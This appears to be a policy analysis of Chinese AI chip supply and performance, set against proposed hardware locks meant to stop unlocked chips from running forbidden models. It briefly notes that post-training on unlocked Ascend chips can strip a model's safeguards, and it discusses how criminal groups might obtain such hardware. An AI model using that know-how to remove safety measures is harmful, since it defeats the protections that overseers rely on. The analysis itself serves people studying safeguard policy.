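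Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers to have 56% in 2026, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to make up the other 23%.

| Measure of the Chinese market | Period | Nvidia or all foreign makers | Huawei or all Chinese makers |
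|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips shipped (IDC) | First half of 2026 | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28% |
| AI servers (TrendForce) | 2026 forecast | All foreign makers 21% | All Chinese makers 79% |
| AI chip revenue | 2026 company forecasts | Nvidia assumes none | Huawei $12 billion |
| Advertised computing power | Year to April 2026 | Nvidia second | Huawei first |

A cheap, slow accelerator adds as much to a chip count as an expensive, fast one. Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590, sold for about $8,500 on average in 2025 and has roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip, by Epoch AI's estimate. A maker could therefore ship many chips and still add little to the supply of computing power.

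### A small share of the world's computing power

To compare makers, Epoch AI converts their output into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's advertised speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, manages about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. The group's estimates for 2026 are:

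| | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip (average) | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.6 | 880,000 |

Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they would provide less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the figure reaches only 6%. The real gap may be wider, because Nvidia's more mature software lets its chips run closer to their advertised speed.

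Huawei's share of the world total is lower still, because several other American companies also make AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped about 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Huawei's share was about 3%. Google's shipments have grown quickly since then. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents to Google in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei is likely to make in the whole year.

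Four other Chinese makers, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, together had 19% of IDC's count, compared with Huawei's 28%. If their chips were as powerful as Huawei's on average, the five companies would produce about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 6% of Nvidia's output. Counting Google, AMD and Amazon as well, the Chinese share of the world's new computing power would be about 5%. This assumption overstates the power of Cambricon's main chip, which is less than half that of Huawei's average chip.

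The 5% is close to the unlocked share assumed in the earlier example of 10 million forbidden agents, which helps the case for a lock meant to limit large-scale use. But it leaves out the Nvidia and AMD chips sold before the lock, and new locked chips would take years to outnumber them.

Estimates of China's AI computing power include Nvidia chips, so they don't measure how much Chinese chip makers produce. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. In October 2026, the group reported an estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

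### What limits production

An AI chip contains one or more dies, which are pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, usually with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Huawei has had trouble getting enough of either.

SMIC makes most of Huawei's new dies. Export controls keep the most advanced printing machines out of China, so SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC also has to print each layer in several passes, which slows production and makes errors more likely.

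A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with an average of *D* per square millimeter, the share of dies of area *A* that have none is

*Y* = *e*<sup>−*DA*</sup>.

Epoch AI uses a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters to show that a smaller share of dies work as die size increases. If 70% of those chips worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same defect rate. This effect also helps explain why Huawei moved to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. A wafer also fits more of the smaller dies, so Huawei would get about three times as many working dies from each wafer.

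Because of this change, the new chip has less computing power than its predecessor. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says the decline may be a sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most of the earlier dies.

Huawei used a shell company to get more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC, in violation of export controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. That stock lasted Huawei through 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by about June 2026, and expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then to replace it. They estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and would need at most a third of that capacity to make millions of Ascend dies.

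They considered memory the tighter limit. China had bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between Washington announcing its HBM controls in December 2024 and the controls taking effect. China's main memory maker, CXMT, had barely started making HBM.

Huawei got around part of the shortage by designing a chip that does not need HBM. The Ascend 950PR probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in quantity. It holds plenty of data but delivers it slowly, at 1.6 terabytes per second compared with 4 for the 950DT, the version with HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production in 2026 breaks down as follows:

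| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

About a third of these chips would depend on foreign memory, and the stockpile should run out this year. The smuggling figures are speculative, since they come from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

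Chinese HBM production is growing fast from a very low base. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Huawei will have to share this supply with Cambricon, Alibaba and others. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's share would be about 3% if output were measured by memory speed, which often matters more when a model is generating an answer.

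In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese HBM capacity would be 18 times what it was at the end of 2026, and Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia might make in 2028, and Nvidia will probably have grown further by 2030. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of processor circuits in its Ascend chips in 2030 to make up for SMIC's older process.

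A lock would also take years to develop and spread. By the time locked chips were common, the supply of unlocked ones could be many times larger than it is today, though still well below Nvidia's output.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of Huawei's output have often been too low. According to McGuire, the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of the year, by IDC's count.

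| Forecast | For | Number of chips | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | All Chinese makers, 2025 | 200,000 | About 800,000 from Huawei alone |
| McGuire, main case, December 2025 | Huawei, 2025 | 400,000 | About 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Huawei, 2025 | 805,000 | About 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, assuming no more foreign HBM | Huawei, 2026 | Under 1 million | 572,000 by June; about 1.5 million expected |
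| McGuire, main and high cases | Huawei, 2026 | 1 million and 2 million | 572,000 by June; about 1.5 million expected |

The Commerce Department's figure looks somewhat more accurate if it covered only chips made entirely in China, since many of Huawei's chips contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. But where the parts came from doesn't matter to someone worried about unlocked chips.

SemiAnalysis looks very accurate for 2025, but the comparison is partly circular because the later figure of 800,000 is also an estimate, and Epoch AI bases its Huawei numbers on outside analysts' work. IDC's count is a better check, though it covers only China.

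Patel and colleagues predicted a decline in 2026, calculating that CXMT could supply enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They wrote that Nvidia and AMD would have "effectively 0 competition in China" once the foreign HBM ran out. They considered whether Huawei might use slower memory, but thought it unsuitable for leading language models or large-scale inference. Huawei then built its main product for 2026 around slower memory, aiming it at the stage of inference when a model reads the prompt and fast memory matters less. Huawei also seems to have had more HBM left than they expected.

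The figure of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 could still prove too high. Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half of the year, 60% more than in the first, though it apparently managed a similar jump in 2025. Cambricon's target looks less realistic. It aimed for 500,000 chips in 2026, up from about 110,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but its 5% share of IDC's count is only about 100,000 chips in six months.

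These mistakes had little effect on estimates of Huawei's share of computing power. McGuire tested a "very aggressive" case in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, and still found that it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which is close to the current estimate. Nvidia's chips are so much more powerful, and improving so quickly, that even a large error in the number of Chinese chips changes the share by only a few percentage points. If the forecast of 1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028 were too low by a factor of four, Huawei would still have only about 4% of Nvidia's output.

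Forecasters have been wrong about the number of Chinese AI chips by hundreds of thousands. Errors that large matter especially to a regulator who wants to keep a model from small groups.

### Sales outside China

Xu said in September that Huawei was supplying AI chips to a limited number of foreign customers, but that it could not make enough even for China and had no plans to expand overseas for now, according to ServerNews. In the reported remarks, Xu did not say who the foreign buyers are, how many chips they have received or how well the systems have worked for them.

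Chinese makers have probably sold few AI chips abroad. When Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 who owned the world's AI chips, it assigned every Huawei Ascend to Chinese customers, "absent evidence of significant sales outside China". This was an assumption, so the estimate could easily have missed a few thousand chips abroad. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data center outside China with a large cluster of AI chips of any make, and argued that China made too few chips to build big data centers both at home and abroad. The 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates that year had as much computing power as half of China's entire production of Huawei chips.

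Demand inside China seems to absorb nearly everything Chinese chipmakers can produce. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, helped by Beijing's pressure on companies to buy domestic products. Huawei also uses many of its own chips. Its data center in Inner Mongolia holds Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or about 9% of what Huawei is likely to make this year. The data center should grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

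For now, this shortage is a strong reason not to expect large market losses. A foreign government or cloud company that disliked an American lock could not easily order 100,000 Ascend chips, since that would be about 7% of Huawei's output and Chinese customers are already waiting. Nvidia would keep many of its unhappy customers because they could not get enough chips elsewhere. That could change if Beijing decides that winning foreign customers is worth leaving some Chinese ones short, or if Chinese HBM production grows as planned.

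The shortage does much less to stop chips from leaking to small groups. If Huawei exported just 1% of its production in 2026, 15,000 chips would leave China, enough for more than 450 of the 32-chip systems that can run Kimi K3. The Ascend 950DT has no official price, but Epoch AI assumes about $20,000, so the chips for one such system would cost about $640,000. A successful extortion group could afford that and might outbid an ordinary customer. It would still have to find a seller, since Huawei's few foreign customers presumably bought the chips for their own use.

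A group that could not buy Ascend chips might still rent them from a data center in China. The data center's owner could monitor what its customers did, as an American cloud company can, but would have no duty to enforce an American list of approved models.

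## How well Chinese data-center chips run current models

Ascend chips are several times slower than Nvidia's newest and have less mature software. These are serious handicaps for training a leading model from scratch, but they matter much less for running a model that another company has trained. Chinese chips already serve some of the strongest open-weight models.

### The chips on paper

Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference when a model reads the prompt, and the 950DT for training and for decode, when the model writes its answer one token at a time. The table compares them with Huawei's 2025 chip, Cambricon's main chip, and Nvidia's B300, H200 and H20. Nvidia cannot legally sell the B300 to China, but it can sell the older H200 and H20 there under license.

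| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | up to 1,400 W | about $40,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | up to 700 W | – |
| Nvidia H20 | about 300 (8-bit) | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 400 W | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2,000 (4-bit) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | – | about $20,000 |
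| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2,000 (4-bit) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | – | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | – | – |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | about 250 (16-bit) | – | – | – | about $8,500 |

Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, announced planned speeds and memory sizes for the Ascend 950 but no power ratings. The finished products may fall short. BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 & Huawei Ascend 950PR*, a weak source, lists the 950PR with 112 GB of memory and 1,560 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI assumed the 950DT's price and expects the units that ship in 2026 to have only 96 GB of memory. The Cambricon speed is based on McGuire's estimate that the chip is 80% as fast as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020.

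Nvidia's power rating for the B300 allows a rough comparison of its efficiency with that of Huawei's chips. An Ascend 950 would have to run on about 210 watts to match the B300's arithmetic per watt, while a 950DT could use 700 watts and match its memory bandwidth per watt. Ascend chips draw hundreds of watts, so they are probably clearly less efficient than the B300 at arithmetic but may come close on memory bandwidth.

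### What the Senate testimony measured

Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and McGuire forecasts that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith, a former National Security Council official, gave both figures to the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) while arguing for tighter export controls.

McGuire compares chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure in the American export rules. TPP multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes, because chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers. The B300 scores 13,500 × 4 = 54,000, which is 6.75 times the Ascend 950's score of 2,000 × 4 = 8,000 and a little over four times the older 910C's score of about 12,500.

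Huawei's own claims imply that each chip in an Nvidia system that was due to launch in late 2026 has about 17 times the computing power of an Ascend 950DT. Xu said that a planned system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia system. The Nvidia system has 72 chips, although its original name, NVL144, counted the two dies in each. Huawei would therefore use 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the power.

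McGuire's forecast of the gap in 2027 may already be too high, because he expected Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, at the end of that year. Huawei now plans to launch one version, the 960DT, in the first quarter, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). Huawei's roadmap lists the 960 at twice the 950's arithmetic speed, which would cut the gap to about ninefold if Huawei could make the chip in quantity.

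All these ratios compare advertised speeds. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C achieved only 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 in practice, although its TPP is about 80% as high.

### Why memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic for inference

TPP is a poor guide to how quickly a chip can answer one user. To write each token, the chip must read from memory all the weights that the model uses for that token. If the model uses *a* weights of *b* bits each and the memory delivers *B* bytes per second, one user can get at most

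8*B*/(*ab*) tokens per second.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the smaller of two open-weight models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. According to NVIDIA, it has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. If each parameter takes 4 bits, the chip has to read 6.5 GB per token. The B300's bandwidth would allow about 1,230 tokens per second, the 950DT's 615 and the 950PR's 246. The H20 would also reach 615, although it has less than a third of the 950DT's processing power. Real systems are slower, partly because chips must also read the record of the conversation and exchange data with each other.

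Arithmetic hardly limits speed in this example, because the Ascend 950 spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 26 billion in all, and the chip could in principle do the arithmetic for 77,000 tokens a second.

A busy service can use that idle capacity by processing many users' requests together. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token, so more users means more arithmetic but no more reading of weights. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, an Ascend 950DT would reach its arithmetic limit at about 125 simultaneous requests and a B300 at about 420. The B300 is at most twice as fast as the 950DT below 125 requests, and its advantage approaches the full 6.75 times above 420. Mixture-of-experts models need more simultaneous requests to reach these limits, because different requests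 use different experts.

Chinese chips are therefore a better substitute for a small group than for a large company. At Epoch AI's prices, the 950DT and the B300 provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. A small group running a few agents would depend mostly on memory bandwidth, so it would get nearly as much per dollar from the 950DT as from the B300. A company serving millions of people would make more use of the B300's extra arithmetic. So would a small group whose agents spend most of their time reading long documents or large programs, because processing input (prefill) needs a lot of arithmetic.

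American officials now also treat memory bandwidth as important. According to McGuire, they privately told chip makers in April 2025 that export controls would cover any chip with memory bandwidth above 1.1 TB/s, regardless of its arithmetic speed. This included the H20, though officials allowed its sale again in July.

Huawei's newest chips seem to beat the H20. Morgan Stanley's figures show the Ascend 950 and Cambricon's newer Siyuan 690 running 50% to 150% faster than the H20 in tokens per second, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*. The article does not give the models or settings used in the comparison. Neither version of the Ascend 950 has more memory bandwidth than the H20, so such a large lead probably comes from tasks where arithmetic speed matters, such as reading prompts or serving many users at once.

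### Linking weak chips together

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks so that they work almost like one computer, whereas Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how Huawei spreads a DeepSeek model's experts over many chips, so each chip holds and reads fewer weights.

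Together, the 384 chips have about 1.2 times the TPP and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of a rack of 72 B300s. But there are 5.3 times as many of them, and each needs its own memory, circuit board, cooling and network connections. The 910C also lacks native support for the 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point formats that many current models use, so it speeds up those models less than a B300 does.

With the newer 950DT, the extra cost depends on the workload. A buyer would need 486 950DTs to match the 4-bit arithmetic of 72 B300s, which at Epoch AI's prices would cost $9.7 million instead of $2.9 million. Matching only the memory bandwidth would take 144, at the same cost as the Nvidia chips. These costs exclude networking.

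Power use grows for similar reasons. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* notes that the 910C does less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's current generation, and a larger system also needs longer connections. Copper cables work well inside a rack, but Huawei uses optical links between racks, which need electronic modules to turn signals into light and back. For a planned system of 4,096 Ascend 960s, Huawei replaced 40,000 ordinary modules with 5,500 of its own design and saved more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

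Beijing gives Chinese data centers energy subsidies for using less efficient domestic chips, according to MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*. A foreign buyer would probably have to pay the full electricity bill.

Larger systems are also harder to use efficiently. All the chips in the CloudMatrix 384 can communicate at full speed simultaneously, but Epoch AI finds that Huawei cannot achieve this in its planned 8,192-chip system, so software will have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips. Huawei's customers can evidently use the smaller systems, since they had installed more than 1,000 systems of 910Cs by September 2026.

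A small group would avoid most of these problems. Kimi K3 runs on four Atlas servers, and smaller models need only one. The problems of linking hundreds or thousands of weak chips mainly affect companies that train large models or serve the public.

### The cost of leaving CUDA

Nvidia's CUDA platform includes tools for programming its chips, libraries of fast routines for common neural-network operations and software for moving data between chips. PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models, works best with CUDA. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) points out that a generation of AI developers learned to use CUDA, which makes switching expensive.

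CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, has its own compiler, routines and communication library, and an add-on lets PyTorch programs use them. Huawei has published CANN's source code and supports popular tools such as vLLM. The Ascend 950 is also easier to program than earlier Ascend chips because, unlike them, it can organize work the way CUDA programs do.

Moore Threads offers a platform called MUSA, which is similar enough to CUDA that a conversion tool can translate much existing code. Programmers still have to test the result and rewrite routines that depend on details of Nvidia's hardware.

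*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) gives the best account of the work involved in porting a model. Yu set up DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a version that can also read images, on a server with 16 Ascend 910 processors. Huawei's version of vLLM needed twelve corrections before both models would work. Some faults caused crashes, but many of the hardest ones silently corrupted the models' calculations. Yu recommends comparing results with those from a trusted system, since nothing else catches such errors.

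The server also failed under heavy use, so Yu added a program that checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it after a crash. The server worked best with about four streams of requests. With six, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed and a long queue built up. Yu turned off several features that would have made the models faster because they were unstable or gave wrong results.

Both models eventually worked. The text model graded the answers of 20 leading AI models to tens of thousands of prompts each, and the image-reading version matched or beat its reference scores on two standard tests. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable and that the main cost of using it is engineering work rather than the price of the chips.

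Yu tested one server with one version of the software, and chose models that use the software's least mature features. Huawei may have fixed some of the faults since then. Once somebody publishes a working setup, others can copy it. A criminal group with one competent engineer might therefore get a popular model running fairly quickly, though it would have more trouble with an unusual one.

Yu's results also suggest that a million agents might need more than the 500,000 Huawei chips estimated earlier, since that figure was based on the assumption that a 32-chip system could handle 64 requests at once without slowing down.

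Nvidia and AMD had trouble with DeepSeek's V4 models too. SemiAnalysis reports that one of Nvidia's inference programs did not work well with V4 and that the firm had to repair part of it. AMD's software also had problems in the first few days, but its engineers greatly improved performance within a month. Huawei demonstrated support for V4 on the day of release.

AI may make it easier to port software to Chinese chips. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes training software that AI agents wrote for both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The Ascend versions trained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. But CUDA's advantage rests largely on the human effort needed to replace it, and that effort is falling.

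### Training on Chinese chips

In the best-known failure, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips in 2025 after encouragement from the Chinese authorities. It ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limits of CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference.

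This account comes from the Financial Times, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The company may also have had only a few months to learn CANN. Still, the failure is consistent with the technical differences between training and inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, and one faulty chip can interrupt all the others, whereas an inference service can restart one server while the rest keep working.

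Other companies have had more success with part of the process. Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mixture of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips, according to Hugging Face. Baidu produced Qianfan VL by further training an existing model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips. Neither case shows that a company can train a leading model from scratch on Chinese chips alone.

In 2026 a research group that included Huawei reported a larger success with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The group used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for post-training, the shorter stage that adjusts a model after its main training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on post-training the V4 models on Ascend chips, measured faster routines on V4-Pro but used the much smaller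 V4-Flash to test whether the training improved the model's abilities.

Post-training is relevant to hardware locks because it can also remove a model's safeguards. The Huawei group's work shows that unlocked Chinese chips can alter even a very large model. Adjusting every weight took at least 1,000 chips, but common methods that change only a small part of a model need far fewer.

The leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for the main stage of training when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. A lock could therefore slow the training of new models even if Chinese chip makers ignored it. It would not affect models whose weights are already public, and Chinese developers could keep training new models on the unlocked Nvidia chips they already own.

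### Running models on Chinese chips

Chinese chips have a much stronger record on inference. In early 2025, the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow offered DeepSeek's R1 model on Ascend chips within weeks of its release. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp that September, Huawei and Cambricon both supported it on the first day. Huawei said it had adapted its entire line of linked Ascend systems for V4.

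Published speeds are scarce and hard to compare. The newsletter article *DeepSeek V4* reports that an Ascend 950 running V4-Pro produces 4,700 tokens per second at a latency of 20 milliseconds. The model is too large for one chip, so the 4,700 figure must be one chip's share of a larger system's output. If the latency is the delay between tokens, each user would get about 50 tokens per second, and each chip would serve about 94 users.

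NVIDIA reports more than 150 tokens per second per user for V4-Pro on its 72-chip GB200 system. That is three times as fast, but the two tests probably made different trade-offs between speed per user and number of users. Even 50 tokens per second is much faster than most people read and would be enough for many automated tasks.

The newsletter also claims that the two companies' chips performed equally well, citing a DeepSeek technique that sped up inference by 1.5 to 1.7 times on both. This shows that the technique works on both kinds of chip, but one could still be faster than the other.

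DeepSeek's plans suggest that supply is now a bigger problem than compatibility. The company warned in April that it would have limited capacity for V4 until Ascend 950 systems arrived later in the year. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to lower V4-Pro's price as Huawei made more of the chips.

This evidence supports the critics of locks on running models. An unlocked Ascend system can run a leading open-weight model correctly and at a useful speed. It would cost a large operator more in chips, electricity and engineering than an equivalent Nvidia system, which might discourage companies that have a choice. A small group that cannot use Nvidia chips for a forbidden model would probably pay the extra cost if it could get the hardware.

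Renting would spare foreign users most of the engineering, because they could leave repairs and restarts to the provider. Huawei planned to open its Ascend 950 cloud service to global markets on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Earlier that month, Huawei and several Chinese partners started up a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) cluster of 950DTs in southern China for overseas customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

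## What unlocked graphics cards a home user could buy

A server full of Ascend chips costs well over $100,000, so someone who wants to run a downloaded model at home usually needs a graphics card that fits in a desktop computer. Moore Threads and a younger Shanghai company, Lisuan, sell such cards for gaming, and Huawei sells one for AI work. None of them is a good buy for most people who can get a card from Nvidia, AMD or Intel. If those three companies' cards were locked, the Chinese cards would become more attractive to anyone who wanted to run a forbidden model.

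### What a lock on the big three would cover

An add-in card is a separate board with its own graphics processor and memory. Computer makers and shops received 11.2 million desktop add-in cards in the third quarter of 2026, according to Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* gives the approximate market shares, which imply these numbers of cards:

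| Maker | Share of add-in cards | Cards in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 89% | 10 million |
| AMD | 9% | 1 million |
| Intel | 2% | 0.2 million |

A lock adopted by Nvidia alone would cover nearly nine in ten new cards, but AMD and Intel would still ship about 1.2 million unlocked cards a quarter, often to the same shops and at similar prices. In June 2026 an American retailer sold an AMD RX 9060 XT for $450 and an Nvidia RTX 5060 for $470, each with 8 GB of memory (Greenbaum, 2026, *China's Own Graphics Cards Simply Can't Compete With New Nvidia GPUs*).

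A lock on all three brands would cover almost every new card, since their rounded shares add up to 100%. Chinese makers sell too few cards to affect those figures. Greenbaum links to a Tom's Hardware report that Lisuan sold out of more than 30,000 gaming cards within 48 hours, which is less than 0.3% of the cards the industry ships in a quarter.

These figures cover new cards only. Peddie expects annual shipments to fall from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028. If they fell at a steady rate, makers would ship about 156 million cards over those four years. CNAS estimates that developing the lock could take up to four years, so it might not arrive until the end of 2028, in which case all of those cards would be unlocked. Falling sales would also mean people replaced their old cards more slowly, so unlocked ones would stay in use longer.

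Add-in cards are also a small part of the PC graphics market. Jon Peddie Research counted 72.8 million PC graphics processors of all kinds in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：Q3全球PC GPU出货量达到7280万颗 同比下降5%* (2026), so add-in cards made up only about 15%. Most of the others share a chip with the computer's main processor and are too slow to be much use for large models. Exceptions include some of AMD's chips for small desktops and the chips in Apple's more expensive Macs, whose graphics circuits can use 100 GB of memory or more. If the rule covered only add-in cards, these American products would be more useful to many home users than anything from a Chinese card maker.

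### Moore Threads

The MTT S80, which Moore Threads introduced in 2022, has 16 GB of memory, as much as many mainstream Nvidia cards, and an advertised bandwidth of 448 GB per second. By 2024 Chinese shops had cut its price to roughly $170, though memory has since become much more expensive.

The Moore Threads S80 is a poor gaming card. *Обзор китайского видеоускорителя Lisuan LX 7G100* (Воробьев, 2026), a review on the Russian site iXBT, puts the S80's performance at best level with the GTX 1650, an entry-level Nvidia card from 2019. Moore Threads has kept updating the S80's drivers, and iXBT has retested the card as new versions came out. The company has also released a newer card, the S90.

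Unlike owners of many obscure cards, an S80 owner does not have to write new code to run a common AI model. Much of the software for running models at home, including Ollama, builds on the open-source program llama.cpp, which supports MUSA, Moore Threads' equivalent of CUDA. Far fewer people have used the MUSA version than the CUDA version, so its faults are more likely to go unnoticed.

The company's next gaming chip, Lushan, could matter more. Moore Threads told investors in September that it expected to launch the chip at the end of 2026 but had not set a sale date, according to IT之家's *摩尔线程“庐山”GPU首发国产硬件光追，预计年底推出* (2026). The company claims Lushan has 15 times the gaming performance and 64 times the AI performance of its earlier cards. A full presentation is due on December 29.

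A Moore Threads product manager has promised that the company's next gaming card, Lushan, will have more memory than any consumer card so far. In *Moore Threads' next 'Lushan' gaming GPU could pack a record 64GB*, Downing (2026) interprets a teaser as pointing to 64GB, four times the memory of the company's S80 and twice that of Nvidia's RTX 5090. Moore Threads had not confirmed the capacity, memory type or bandwidth when One Percent Lows published *Moore Threads teases Lushan GPU with largest consumer VRAM capacity* (2026) in late November.

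Moore Threads is aiming the card at people who run models at home. It says Lushan will run Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordméretű memóriával érkezik a Lushan GPU* (2026). This claim is modest, since a 64 GB card could hold the model uncompressed at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits, such a card could hold up to 128 billion parameters, with no room for working memory, and Kimi K3 would still need at least 24 such cards.

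Lushan's memory bandwidth, which is unknown, matters more than its claimed AI performance. A model that filled 60 GB and used all its weights for every token would need 900 GB per second of bandwidth, twice the S80's, to produce 15 tokens per second. Faster arithmetic would mainly help the card process long prompts. If Lushan has a lot of slow memory, it will best suit mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

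### Lisuan

Lisuan's LX 7G100 went on sale in China in 2026 for 3,299 yuan, or about $485 to $500. It has 12 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 432 GB per second. Lisuan marketed it as a rival to Nvidia's RTX 4060, a mainstream card from 2023.

Independent tests contradict that claim but disagree about how far short the card falls. Воробьев found it comparable to the older RTX 3060, and a Chinese reviewer whom Greenbaum cites thought it barely reached that level. A later test by the German magazine PC Games Hardware found the RTX 3060 twice as fast and the RTX 4060 more than 2.2 times as fast, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Tesztelték a kínai Lisuan Tech LX 7G100 kártyáját* (2026). In that test the Lisuan was 5% faster than AMD's nine-year-old RX 580. The reviewers may have chosen different games and settings, which can greatly affect results on a card with immature drivers.

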